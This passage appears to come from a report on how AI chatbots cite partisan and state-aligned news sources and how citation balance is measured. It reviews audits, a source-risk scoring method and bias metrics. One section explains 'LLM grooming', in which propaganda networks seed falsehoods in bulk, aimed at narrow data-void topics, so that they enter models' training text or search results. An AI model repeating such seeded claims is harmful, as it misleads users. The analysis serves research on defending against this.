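The BBC is a hard case because the definition mentions funding as well as control. British households pay for the BBC through a licence fee, and the government sets the amount. Labelling every BBC story "state-funded" would be defensible as fact, but it would suggest that the government controls the content, which it does not. The funding is relevant when the story is about the licence fee itself, and a system should mention it then.

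Turkey's state-run Anadolu Agency is a good source for what the Turkish government announced this morning, but a poor one for whether the government handled an earthquake well. An Anadolu report also does not independently confirm a ministry's statement if the agency got its information from that ministry.

Suppose a tenants' union publishes an article about evictions and links to the court records. The union has a stake in the issue, but the system can open the records and cite them directly. The union's interest then affects only which records it selected, so the system should check whether the other records support the same conclusion.

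No such records exist for the landlords' forecast of a 12% rise, because it concerns future rents. If the site publishes its data and method, another economist can rerun the calculation, and the funding matters less. The funding matters most if the site publishes only the number, because readers then have to rely on the word of someone whom landlords pay.

### Partisan sites in election answers

American journalists call sites like the Beacon "pink slime", after a meat by-product. They look like local newspapers, but partisan groups create and fund them (GBH, 2025). The company Metric Media set up as many as 1,200 conservative sites before the 2020 election, according to The New York Sun. Axios' *Democrats' swing-state local news ploy* (2022) counted at least 51 on the Democratic side, which mixed local sports and attractions with slanted political news. That mixture makes them hard to recognise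 from a single article.

In September 2026, NewsGuard's analysts published an audit in Politico Magazine of how seven chatbots use such sites. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), the analysts asked election questions involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites and collected 168 answers, 24 per chatbot. Of these, 81 (48.2%) cited at least one partisan site, but only one identified a cited site as partisan. In 13 answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text itself, though other links sometimes followed.

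| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17 |
| Copilot | 13 |
| Perplexity | 13 |
| Claude | 12 |
| Gemini | 10 |
| Meta AI | 9 |
| Grok | 7 |

The analysts built their questions around these sites, so 48.2% is not an estimate of how often ordinary voters encounter them. The disclosure result is more informative because it covers only answers that had already cited a partisan site. Of those 81 answers, 80 gave the reader no warning.

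Left-leaning sites appeared in 61 answers and right-leaning ones in 20. These add up to 81, so apparently no answer cited sites from both sides. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often in the period, which could explain the difference even if the chatbots had no preference.

The missing information is sometimes public. Two of these publications, The Alaska Independent and The Alaska Navigator, covered Alaska's Senate race. On August 7 the Juneau Independent, a local news outlet, reported that American Independent Media was behind The Alaska Independent and that One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, was behind The Alaska Navigator. The Juneau Independent also had to explain that it was not connected to The Alaska Independent. A system that relies on names alone could easily confuse the two.

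Huo tested ChatGPT less than two weeks before the election. When asked which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed McCann first, for having the "most detailed published affordability plan", and linked to the Beacon. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), ChatGPT cited the Beacon's network in 19 answers, about half of those in the test. Google's products avoided promoting the same sites, Huo reports, so a search system can keep them out.

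### State media in answers about foreign affairs

In October and November 2025, Siskind asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about the wars in Gaza and Ukraine and the tensions over Taiwan. Each conflict had about 20 neutral questions and two more sets, each worded to favour one side. Every question ended with "Cite your sources." State-aligned sources appeared in 57% of responses. Changing the wording made little difference in some cases. For example, Al Jazeera appeared for 70% of the neutral questions on Gaza and 65% of those worded in Israel's favour.

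Siskind reports that chatbots directed users to Al Jazeera 52% of the time. The memo lists 171 questions, so three chatbots would have given about 513 answers, and Al Jazeera's 228 citations could cover at most 44% of those. The 52% must therefore be the share of questions for which at least one of the three chatbots cited Al Jazeera. If the 57% was counted in the same way, the share of individual answers is lower.

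The list of state-aligned sources is also broad. About a third of its more than 60 entries are embassies, ministries and official documents, including China's constitution. Some of the questions call for this material. For example, the Kremlin's website is the right source for "What are Russia's stated justifications for the invasion?" Congress.gov, an American government site, is not on the list, though it was the second most cited source overall.

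Some of the citations would be hard to defend even with a narrower list. Asked for the latest casualty figures in Ukraine, Claude cited Pravda, a network of websites that republishes Russian state news under names that look independent. Siskind found no Pravda page among the first 100 Google results for the same question. According to the memo, AI systems rely on state media mainly because they can access it. State media are free to read, while 71% of major news sites in a study the memo cites blocked AI systems from retrieving their articles.

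An AI system can cite a state outlet without endorsing its claims. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) measured whether answers repeated false claims. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. Each became two questions, a neutral one ("did this happen?") and a leading one ("why did this happen?"). In mid-July the testers put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines, three of which also gave AI summaries.

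NPR checked whether each answer opened with a correct reply or challenged the premise, accurately analysed the claim or its sourcing at any point, and reached the right conclusion. Answers that met all three criteria counted as debunks, those that met none as complete failures, and the rest as muddled. On average, the chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the claims. For example, when asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six rejected the premise.

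The chatbots also challenged falsehoods more often than ordinary search results did, even though a search needed only one accurate and relevant link anywhere on the first page to avoid a failure. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both. Google's summaries debunked most claims, while Bing's failed to debunk most of them. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many "failed" answers gave useful context and links.

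For the most part, AI answers cited state media about as often as search results did. Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones did. The sources may have misled the model, but if few reliable outlets had covered a claim, that would also lead the model both to cite state-aligned sources and to fail.

### Seeding or lack of coverage

In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of answers. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), NewsGuard argued that the network was aiming at chatbots more than at human readers. Researchers call this LLM grooming, which means publishing falsehoods in bulk so that they enter a model's training text or search results.

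Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute both the figure and the explanation. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions or its scoring rules, for using obscure questions designed to evade safety filters, and for counting answers against the chatbots even when they had flagged a claim as disinformation. In their own test, they asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times each in Britain and four times each in Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported disinformation and 34 (8%) cited Pravda sites.

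Their alternative explanation is data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. Three of the 13 questions covered well-known false claims that major media had debunked. The other ten, including five of NewsGuard's, concerned narrow claims, such as details about biological laboratories in Armenia. All 34 Pravda citations appeared in answers to these narrow questions. The researchers argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda should have been cited in answers to all kinds of questions.

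That argument counts against the idea that Pravda has changed models' answers in general. It counts less against deliberate seeding, because a propagandist who knew about data voids would target narrow topics and produce the same pattern. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be doing this. Alyukov and colleagues themselves note that someone can create a void artificially. The two explanations are compatible, because a lack of coverage creates an opportunity for seeding.

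Later evidence fits this view. A working paper by the political scientist Morgan Wack, which NPR cites, found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones. The language of the question matters for a similar reason. In a NewsGuard audit, leading chatbots spread false pro-China claims 33% of the time in Mandarin, where state-sponsored content dominates, and 24% in English. A House race in western Michigan may also be a data void if local newspapers have written little about the candidates' plans.

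A system that rarely repeats these sites' false claims must still decide how to present the sites. Four of the 34 answers that cited Pravda used it to support a false claim. Of the other 30, about a third presented its stories as one side of "conflicting reports", a form of false balance, and only one explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation.

### Excluding, labelling or adding context

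The simplest remedy is to keep such outlets out of the retrieved material. Siskind recommends that AI companies rank state-aligned media lower, especially when independent sources exist, and label them when they appear. In a data void, where little has been published on a topic, removing these outlets may leave nothing, and a system should then tell the user that it found no independent coverage.

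Zhou and Qian (2026), in *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, propose to decide page by page, for each question, before the model writes anything. A reviewer rates the page from 0 to 1 on four scales: the source's stake in the question (*I*), how strongly the page argues for one side (*A*), how far it hides the connection (*O*), and how independent it appears (*P*). The score is

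*S* = (*I* × *A* × *O* × *P*)^(1/4)

If the landlords' article were rated 1 for its stake and 0.75 on each of the other scales, it would score about 0.81 on the rent question. On a football question, its stake (*I*) would be 0, and so would its score. The system then passes the page, excludes it, sends it to a human reviewer if information is missing, or "contextualises" it, which means using it and telling the reader about the connection.

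A zero on any scale makes the formula's whole score zero. If the site printed "funded by landlords" at the foot of every page, *O* would drop to 0 and the page would pass without a note. But the model may receive only an excerpt, and the user sees only the answer, so the disclosure would not reach the user. Zhou and Qian warn about this loss and say that a low score does not certify independence. A developer could avoid the problem by adding a note whenever the stake is high and using the full score only to decide on exclusion.

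Their trial gives an idea of how much evidence exclusion removes. Two reviewers rated 200 real web pages for 20 questions. Withholding every page that scored 0.5 or more, along with those they could not assess, removed 38% of the evidence, weighted toward higher-ranked pages. Nineteen of the 20 questions kept at least three pages. A stricter threshold of 0.4 removed 54%. Only one person rated each page. The trial also generated no answers, so whether adding context improves what users read is still untested.

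Some chatbots already add context unprompted. When the NPR testers asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT wrote that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. Where a chatbot puts this context also matters. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that the story lacked official confirmation. Wack doubted that a caveat helps much after the falsehood has been repeated so many times.

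Another option is to display ratings next to the answer. Since May 2026, NewsGuard's browser extension, which costs $4.95 a month, has shown its reliability ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. The ratings reach only subscribers and don't affect which sources the model uses. They also can't replace a statement of who funds the outlet, since a party-funded site might be fairly reliable on the facts it chooses to print. Giving labels to the model instead is risky too, since Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim that carried an accurate note about shared origin.

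For most sources with a stake in a story, a short note beside the claim loses the least information. Excluding a site is easier to justify when it misrepresents what it is. Renée DiResta, who studies online influence campaigns at Georgetown University, told Huo that it makes sense for campaigns to tailor their messages to chatbots, but that posing as a news outlet is deception.

### The raters' own interests

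Each of these remedies requires someone to decide which outlets are interested parties, and those who offer to do it have their own interests. NewsGuard sells ratings, so an audit that finds chatbots citing bad sites also helps promote its product. NewsGuard wrote the election audit and supplied the false claims and fact-checks for NPR's test, although NPR did the scoring. FDD takes positions on American policy towards several of the governments on its list.

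NewsGuard usually answers charges of bias by saying that it publishes its criteria and applies them to every site regardless of politics. The election audit offers some support for this, since it used equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning sites and reported three times as many citations of the left-leaning ones. Siskind instead concedes in the memo that ratings of media bias are subjective, but argues that state alignment is easier to establish because it rests on facts such as ownership. The omission of Congress.gov suggests that choosing which governments to list still takes a good deal of judgement.

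Language models do not remove the need for human raters. When FDD's researchers gave Claude a list of the outlets in their study and asked which were state-aligned, it missed Iran's state-owned Press TV and added a Cuban agency that was not on the list.

Using several raters helps only if they work separately. To identify state media, NPR combined five databases, but one was based on another, and a third came from the French government, which has its own conflict with Russia. A developer can rely less on raters by showing users the fact behind a rating instead of the rating. If an answer wrongly describes a site as "funded by landlords", the site's owners can use their financial accounts to get the description corrected, whereas a score of 40 out of 100 is much harder to challenge.

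## How balanced the cited outlets are

Citation balance is how the political spread of cited outlets, from left to right, compares with a stated baseline. Judging it takes many answers, whereas a single answer can show that a system cited a landlord group's site without saying who funds it. Auditors usually report the spread in detail but say less about the baseline, even though changing the baseline can turn a left-leaning result into a right-leaning one.

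### Measuring the spread

The simplest measure of balance is the share of citations that goes to each group, such as 60% to left-leaning outlets, 30% to centrist ones and 10% to right-leaning ones. These shares don't show how many outlets were cited, so the 60% could come from thirty newspapers or from one.

The usual measure of how concentrated citations are among outlets is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which competition regulators use to assess mergers. It is the sum of the squares of each outlet's share of the citations. Dividing 1 by the HHI gives the effective number of sources, which is the number of equally cited outlets that would produce the same HHI.

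If an answer to the rent question cites all ten articles, each outlet has a share of 0.1. The squared shares add up to 10 × 0.01 = 0.10, so the effective number is 10. If the articles are grouped by origin instead, the agency story has a share of 0.5 and the other five origins have 0.1 each. The squared shares then add up to 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30, so the effective number is about 3.3. This is lower than the actual number of origins, six, because one origin supplies half the articles.

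The same calculation can be applied to owners. Carragher (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, used Wikipedia and Wikidata to identify the owners of 9,761 news sites and measured how concentrated web traffic is in 77 countries. The UK has 215 identified owners but an effective number of about 5.3, because the BBC gets 40% of the traffic. Türkiye has fewer owners, 26, but a higher effective number of about 7.4.

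Many audits use the Gini coefficient instead. It is 0 when every outlet on the list is cited equally often and approaches 1 when one outlet has nearly all the citations. It can be misleading because it covers only outlets that the system cited at least once. Suppose a system cites two outlets 50 times each, which gives a Gini of 0. If it then adds 50 more outlets and cites each of them once, the Gini rises to 0.63, as if the system had become less fair. The effective number rises from 2 to about 4.5, which better matches what most people would mean by variety.

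One way to compare a mix of citations with a baseline is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's share of the citations and its share in the baseline. It equals the fraction of citations that would have to move to another group to match the baseline. A mix of 60/30/10 (left, centre, right) is (0.267 + 0.033 + 0.233)/2 = 0.27 from equal thirds. If the relevant articles available to the system were split 50/30/20, the same mix would be only (0.10 + 0 + 0.10)/2 = 0.10 from that baseline.

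This distance doesn't show which way a mix leans, so it has to be reported along with the shares. A 40/30/30 mix is also 0.10 from the 50/30/20 supply, but it leans the opposite way. Small samples inflate the distance. A system that drew 30 citations at random from that supply would be about 0.10 away from it on average, and one that drew 3,000 would be about 0.01 away.

### Four baselines for the same citations

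The table compares the 60/30/10 mix with four baselines. All the numbers are invented.

| Baseline | Left / centre / right | Distance | Direction of tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 33 / 33 / 33 | 0.27 | Left |
| Audience share | 40 / 25 / 35 | 0.25 | Left |
| Available coverage | 50 / 30 / 20 | 0.10 | Left |
| Ordinary search results | 65 / 30 / 5 | 0.05 | Right |

The system is the same in every row. A critic could truthfully report that it tilts strongly to the left, and the company would also be right to reply that it leans slightly to the right of ordinary search.

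Giving each of the three groups a third of the citations requires no data and doesn't favor outlets that already dominate the market. But it assumes that the groups are natural and that each has published enough worth citing, and neither is always true. If few right-leaning outlets have covered the rent law, a system can give them a third of its citations only by citing weak articles or reprints. In countries with many parties, it isn't clear that there should be three groups.

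Audience share has democratic appeal as a baseline because the public chooses which outlets to read, and it can be measured from surveys or web traffic. However, people visit outlets for football and recipes as well as politics, and popularity is weak evidence that an outlet has the best article on a given question. Under this baseline, a British system should give the BBC about 40% of its citations, and a system in a country where state media dominate should mostly cite state media. Carragher found that when people asked questions in their national language, AI systems cited that country's state-controlled outlets at 1.01 times their share of traffic, which is almost perfect balance by this standard. Commercial outlets with similar traffic were cited at 0.61 times their share. The citations therefore show no favouritism towards state media when compared with traffic share, but a preference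 of 1.65 to 1 when compared with similar commercial outlets.

Available coverage is the fairest baseline for judging a system's selection, because a system can't cite articles that nobody wrote. Available coverage is hard to measure because someone has to collect the relevant articles for each question and decide which are good enough to count before updates replace them. This baseline also reflects any slant in the press as a whole. A network of partisan sites can shift it by publishing in bulk, unless the auditor counts the origins of articles instead of the articles themselves.

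Ordinary search results show what the user would probably have seen without the AI system, and they are easy to collect. But they carry over any slant the search engine has, and they differ between search engines. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared the ranked results of Google and Bing for 100 queries and found a similarity score of 0.14, where 1 means identical lists. Google's ordinary results were more similar to its own AI Overviews than to Bing's results.

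The choice of baseline should depend on the question. If the complaint is that a system unfairly passes over right-leaning outlets, the right baseline is available coverage counted by origin, despite the work involved. Ordinary search is a better baseline for finding out whether the mix of news people get changes when they switch to AI. An equal split among left, center and right is hard to defend for either purpose, although simply comparing the left share with the right share comes close to using one.

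### How an outlet gets its leaning

All of these comparisons need a label for each outlet. One way to assign labels is to have experts read the outlets. Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), an American rating site, places outlets on a scale from left to right. Many audits use its scores, but its coverage is limited. Grossman and colleagues found MBFC ratings for only about half of the sources that Google's products retrieved for questions about American politicians.

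Another way is to score an outlet by its audience. Yang used a dataset built from 1.5 million Twitter users whom researchers had matched to American voter records. An outlet scores close to −1 if mostly Democrats share its links and close to +1 if mostly Republicans do. The outlets with scores accounted for 98.6% of the news citations. Audience scores can also come from surveys. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), an Icelandic study, used a national survey and warned that such scores describe an outlet's audience, not the slant of the cited article.

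Audience scores can produce strange results for foreign outlets. In Yang's data, the Spanish newspaper El País, the Russian business site RBC and the Chinese portal Sina all count as left-leaning because of who shares them in the United States. El País, RBC and the French newspaper Le Monde account for 3.9 percentage points of the 14.5% left-leaning share for OpenAI's models.

Researchers also have to decide where the centre ends. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) used MBFC scores and classed outlets below −3.5 as left-leaning, so NBC News, at −3.6, was left-leaning by a tenth of a point. Yang set the limits at −0.33 and 0.33 on the audience scale, which put The New York Times and CNN in the centre. Classifying just those two as left-leaning would raise the left-leaning share of Perplexity's citations from 23.6% to 26.9%.

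An average score avoids the cut-offs but hides the spread. A system that cites only centrist outlets can have the same average as one that cites only the two extremes.

The more serious limit is that the labels rate whole outlets, while readers see individual articles. Suppose an answer to the rent question cites a left-rated, a centrist and a right-rated paper, and all three carry the agency story. The leanings are evenly split and the effective number of outlets is 3, but the reader gets the same economist's forecast three times. A conservative paper can also publish a tenant's column in favour of the cap, and the citation will still count as right-leaning. An auditor could have people judge each cited article with the outlet's name removed, but this is slow, and none of the outlet-level audits below did it.

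### Audits of concentration

Yang's audit has the advantage of using real questions, taken from AI Search Arena, where people put a question to two AI search systems and pick the better answer. Between March and May 2025, AI Search Arena collected about 24,000 conversations with 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. The answers contained 366,087 citations, of which 9% went to news outlets.

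OpenAI's models cited 707 news outlets, but Reuters received 22.8% of their news citations and the Associated Press 12.2%. The shares Yang lists for the top 20 outlets imply an effective number of about 12, meaning that the citations were as concentrated as if they had been split equally among about 12 outlets. The effective number was at least 80 for Google's and Perplexity's models. The Gini coefficient, which is higher when citations are spread less evenly, was 0.83 for OpenAI, 0.77 for Perplexity and 0.69 for Google. Perplexity's coefficient is higher than Google's, although its top 20 outlets took a smaller share of its citations (28.5% against 31.9%), because it also cited hundreds of outlets only once or twice.

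Minici and colleagues compared three language models with Google News. Every evening for a week in May 2025, they asked GPT-4o-Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash for the ten latest articles on each of 24 topics, such as the Gaza war and American tariffs. Google News returned about 20 different outlets per topic over the week. GPT-4o-Mini returned 11, Claude 13 and Gemini 15, though Gemini's shortfall could be due to chance. Only GPT-4o-Mini distributed its articles among outlets significantly less evenly than Google News did. The researchers requested lists of links, so the results may not apply to answers written in prose.

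In October and November 2025, the think tank IPPR tested four tools with 100 news queries written by another AI model and analysed more than 2,500 links. The table combines figures from IPPR's *Revealed* (2026) and Tobitt's *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* (2026).

| Tool | Most-cited news outlet | Its share of news links | Answers citing the BBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The Guardian | 27% | 0% |
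| Gemini | The Guardian | 37% | 0% |
| Google AI Overviews | BBC | 41% | 52.5% |
| Perplexity | BBC | 31% | 36% |

One dominant outlet limits the effective number of outlets, however many others a system cites. The BBC received 41% of the links in AI Overviews, so the effective number for AI Overviews can't exceed 1/0.41², or about 6. AI Overviews appeared for only 61 of the 100 queries, so its figures come from the smallest sample.

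The share of answers and the share of links can give quite different impressions. The Guardian appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers but supplied 27% of its news links. The Telegraph appeared in 4% of answers, GB News in 3% and the Daily Mail in none. IPPR wrote in its headline that ChatGPT draws more on GB News than on the BBC, which is true but mostly reflects the BBC's absence from ChatGPT's answers.

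Carragher's comparison is the broadest, covering five systems in up to 76 countries with counts from a commercial database of AI answers. In the median country, Gemini's citations were 2.08 times as concentrated as web traffic to the same outlets. The figure was 1.60 for Copilot, 1.57 for AI Overviews, 1.35 for ChatGPT and 1.23 for Grok. Grouping outlets by owner lowered all five ratios, to between 1.11 and 1.79. Carragher notes that some of this concentration may be unavoidable because an answer has room for only a few sources.

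Popular outlets weren't always the ones that gained. The most-cited outlet was also the most-visited in only 21 of 76 countries. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) found that AI Overviews linked to the 1,000 most popular websites more often than ordinary search did, but Grossman and colleagues found that they did so slightly less often, by 1.3 percentage points. The studies used different queries and popularity rankings, and both covered all kinds of websites, so neither settles the question for news.

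### Audits of political leaning

In Yang's data, left-leaning outlets received many more citations than right-leaning ones.

| Models | Left-leaning | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 0.3% |
| Google | 26.3% | 0.8% |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 1.2% |

Nearly all the rest went to centrist outlets. OpenAI's models are the furthest of the three from equal thirds, at 0.52, but mainly because they cite so many centrist outlets such as Reuters. The gap between left and right remained when Yang controlled for the topic and type of question, the user's country and other features. Yang calls this gap a pronounced liberal bias. However, the analysis doesn't compare the citations with what outlets on each side had published, and most of the questions were about subjects such as technology and entertainment.

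Minici and colleagues, working in the same spring, found that GPT-4o-Mini and Claude cited outlets further to the right than Google News did, while Gemini cited outlets slightly further to the left. The differences were fractions of a point on a seven-point scale. Aral and colleagues similarly report that AI Overviews cited fewer left-leaning sources and more centrist and right-leaning ones than ordinary Google results did.

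These findings are compatible with Yang's. Earlier audits that Yang reviews found that Google's results favour left-leaning outlets, so a system can cite far more left-leaning than right-leaning outlets and still lean less to the left than Google does.

*ChatGPT as a news recommender system* (Schatto-Eckrodt et al.) compared ChatGPT's website with its API, the interface that software developers use, based on more than 24,000 answers to news questions collected over five weeks in German-speaking countries. According to The Decoder, the average leaning of the cited outlets was close to that of Germany's population, at 3.89 to 3.98 on a seven-point scale. When the researchers asked for a wider range of sources, the website listed 1.9 times as many sites, but the additions included partisan and propaganda outlets such as the Pravda network, and some domains that did not exist.

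The effect of a baseline is clearest in a study of parties rather than outlets. Just before the 2024 European Parliament and American presidential elections, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, sent neutral election queries to four search engines and two chatbots, Copilot and ChatGPT. They collected about 4,360 pages of search results and 205 chatbot answers, and counted the parties and politicians mentioned in them.

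In the five EU countries studied, the radical right's share of mentions on Google was 32 percentage points higher than its share of the 2019 vote, 30 points higher than its share in the polls, and 17 points higher than its share of media coverage. The gap is therefore nearly halved when the baseline is media coverage instead of past votes. ChatGPT, which had no web access in this test, overrepresented the radical right compared with votes and polls but not compared with media coverage.

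The American results similarly depended on one topic, the economy. Of the Google results that raised a political issue, 83% raised one that matters more to Republican voters. Without the economy, which matters to nearly everyone, the figure was 62%.

Damião and colleagues did not measure the tone of mentions, which can be hostile. A system that cites only left-leaning outlets might still mention the radical right often, because those outlets write about it frequently. Their finding is therefore weak evidence of which outlets a system favours, and it doesn't contradict the audits that found a tilt to the left.

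### Reasons other than politics

An uneven mix of outlets doesn't show that a model prefers one side. The name-swapping experiments showed that models treat the same text differently under different outlets' names, but we can't tell from citation counts whether the mix comes from that preference or from one of several more ordinary causes.

Publishers can use a robots.txt file to tell automated crawlers which pages to avoid. Grossman and colleagues found 21 popular publishers, including The New York Times, CNN, the BBC and Reuters, that Gemini never cited in answers to thousands of queries, although ordinary Google Search and AI Overviews each used them for at least 20 queries. All 21 use robots.txt to block Google-Extended, the setting that controls whether Gemini may use a site. AI Overviews were also less likely than ordinary search to cite sites with this block, even though Google says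 the setting doesn't affect AI Overviews. The sites may share some other feature that makes AI Overviews less likely to cite them.

If half of the right-leaning articles in the earlier 50/30/20 supply are on sites that block the crawler, the system can retrieve only 50/30/10, or about 56/33/11 after rescaling to 100%. The 60/30/10 mix lies 0.10 from everything published but only 0.04 from what the system could retrieve, so the block accounts for more than half of the apparent tilt. An auditor who uses available coverage as the baseline should report both figures, so that readers can judge whether the system chose fairly from what it could retrieve and also see how much published coverage its users are missing.

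The IPPR results may show how blocking AI crawlers can shift the political balance of cited outlets. The BBC blocks these crawlers, and the Guardian came first on both tools that never cited the BBC. The BBC came first on the two tools that did cite it. Removing the country's largest news source leaves a lot of room for the next one, which in this case is the left-leaning Guardian. In the United States, blocking may shift the balance to the right, since the publishers missing from Gemini include CNN, NPR and NBC News but not Fox News.

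Blocks work only if AI companies respect them. Perplexity cited the BBC heavily despite the block. Tobitt reports that the internet company Cloudflare accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers. Perplexity said it respects robots.txt and also works with outside crawling companies.

In the German study, Welt and Bild, two conservative newspapers owned by Axel Springer, made up about 13% of references on ChatGPT's website and 2% through the API. Axel Springer has a licensing agreement with OpenAI, which may explain why its newspapers appeared more often on the website. But the website also cited public broadcasters almost three times as often as the API did (34.6% against 12.2%), so the two versions differ in more than their treatment of licensing partners.

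The Guardian also has a licence with OpenAI, which could explain its position on ChatGPT but not its even higher share on Gemini, a Google product. If licences do raise an outlet's share, they seem to favour the right in Germany and the left in Britain because of which outlets signed. Better evidence would come from asking the same questions before and after an outlet signs a deal, and comparing the change in its share with that of similar outlets that did not sign.

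The Canadian study *AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026) found that models readily covered stories from paywalled outlets and cited the paywalled pages directly. This gives some reason to doubt that free articles crowd out paid ones, and paywalls may block software less reliably than they block human readers.

Researchers at Karlstad University asked Microsoft's Copilot about Taiwan's 2024 presidential election in English, German, Swedish and both forms of written Chinese. In every language, Copilot relied disproportionately on British and American media such as The Economist and the BBC, according to the university's *New Study Reveals How AI Search Engines Reshape Access to Political News* (2025). No major Swedish commercial news outlet appeared in the Swedish answers, although these outlets had covered the election and the researchers used a Swedish internet address. The researchers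 attribute this to the publishers blocking AI crawlers. An Australian study of Copilot found no Australian sources in the answers to three of its seven news prompts, according to the University of Sydney's *Australian journalism ‘sidelined’ in AI-generated news summaries on Copilot, research shows*.

The language of a question can also affect how often answers cite state media. In Carragher's data from AI Search Arena, when questions were in a country's own language, 16.7% of citations of that country's outlets were to state-controlled media, compared with 6.0% when questions were in English. Russia and China account for most of the difference, perhaps because state-controlled outlets publish so much of the material available in Russian and Chinese.

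How much each side publishes varies by topic and by week. This may explain the surplus of left-leaning sites in NewsGuard's election audit. ChatGPT's many mentions of the European radical right matched the attention it was already getting from the media. Without a count of the articles available for each question, an auditor can't tell whether a system selects unfairly or reflects an uneven supply. None of the audits of cited outlets described here included such a count.

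The cause of the imbalance may matter little to readers, since someone who relies on ChatGPT for British news sees a lot of the Guardian and nothing from the BBC whether the reason is a contract, a crawler setting or a bias in the model. But the cause affects which remedy will work. Retraining a model to cite right-leaning outlets more often will achieve little if those outlets are missing because they block the crawler.

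### Whether users notice

Users seem unlikely to correct imbalances in the cited outlets. Yang analyzed 1,534 AI Search Arena comparisons in which each answer cited at least one news outlet and the user picked a winner. Neither the political leaning nor the quality of the cited outlets had a statistically significant effect on the user's choice, while longer answers did better.

The result is less conclusive for right-leaning outlets than it sounds, because they received only about 1% of the citations, which left little variation to learn from. People who volunteer to compare AI systems may also care less about sources than someone checking the news before an election. Still, a company would probably not learn from user ratings that its system almost never cites one side of the press.

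## Whether the wording of the answer favours a side

An answer can cite a balanced set of outlets and still favour one side through its wording. Here are two answers to the question "Will the new rent law raise rents?" Both draw on all six origins, and every statement after each answer's opening sentence matches its source.

*Answer A.* "Rents look set to climb. A housing economist warns that rents on new leases could jump by 5%, because landlords will set opening rents higher. Another outlet points out that landlords will sell up, pushing rents higher, and a site funded by landlords expects a 12% surge. Two outlets claim that little will change. Government figures give average rents for recent years."

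*Answer B.* "Rents may hardly move. Two outlets explain that the new protection for tenants should bring little or no rise in what people pay. One economist claims that rents on new leases could edge up by 5%. Another outlet and a site funded by landlords also predict a rise. Government figures give average rents for recent years."

| Device | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Opens with a rise | Opens with little change |
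| Length | 42 words on forecasts of a rise, 7 on forecasts of little change | 25 words and 19 words |
| Verbs of attribution | The economist "warns", the two outlets "claim" | The two outlets "explain", the economist "claims" |
| Loaded terms | "jump", "surge" | "protection for tenants", "edge up" |
| Omission | Why two outlets expect little change | Why the economist expects a rise, and the 12% figure |

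"Explain" and "point out" present a statement as true, while "claim" casts doubt on it. An editor could defend almost any of these choices individually, but within each answer they all favour the same side.

The slant in Answer B is harder to detect. The answer uses 25 words for the three origins that predict a rise and 19 for the two that don't, which is close to proportional, so a check on length alone would miss the slant.

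### Scoring answers against a list of faults

An auditor can write down the possible faults and score each answer against them. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses five, which the company calls axes:

- *User invalidation:* dismissing the user's view in political terms, beyond any disagreement about facts, for instance by putting the user's phrase in scare quotes.
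- *User escalation:* repeating and amplifying the political slant of the question.
- *Personal political expression:* presenting a political opinion as the model's own.
- *Asymmetric coverage:* stressing one perspective or omitting others when several are legitimate and the user did not ask for one side.
- *Political refusals:* declining a political question without a valid reason under the Model Spec.

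OpenAI wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics taken from American party platforms and cultural disputes. The five versions range from emotionally charged liberal wording, through neutral wording, to emotionally charged conservative wording. For example, the neutral question about the southern border asks what role it plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative version begins "Our country is being invaded". GPT-5 thinking, acting as an LLM grader (a language model that scores other models' answers against written criteria), listed the faults in each answer and gave it an overall score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased.

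For the two older models, OpenAI gives only worst-case scores, 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. It reports that the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. The scores have no natural unit, and even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero, so the scores are mainly useful for comparing models on this test.

The models were nearly objective on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderately biased on charged ones. When they failed, they mostly stated opinions as their own, covered one side more fully or amplified the user's language. They rarely refused to answer or dismissed the user.

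Charged liberal questions shifted the answers more than charged conservative ones did. This could reflect a leftward tendency in the models, but the two sets of questions are not exact counterparts, and more emotive wording in the liberal questions would produce the same result.

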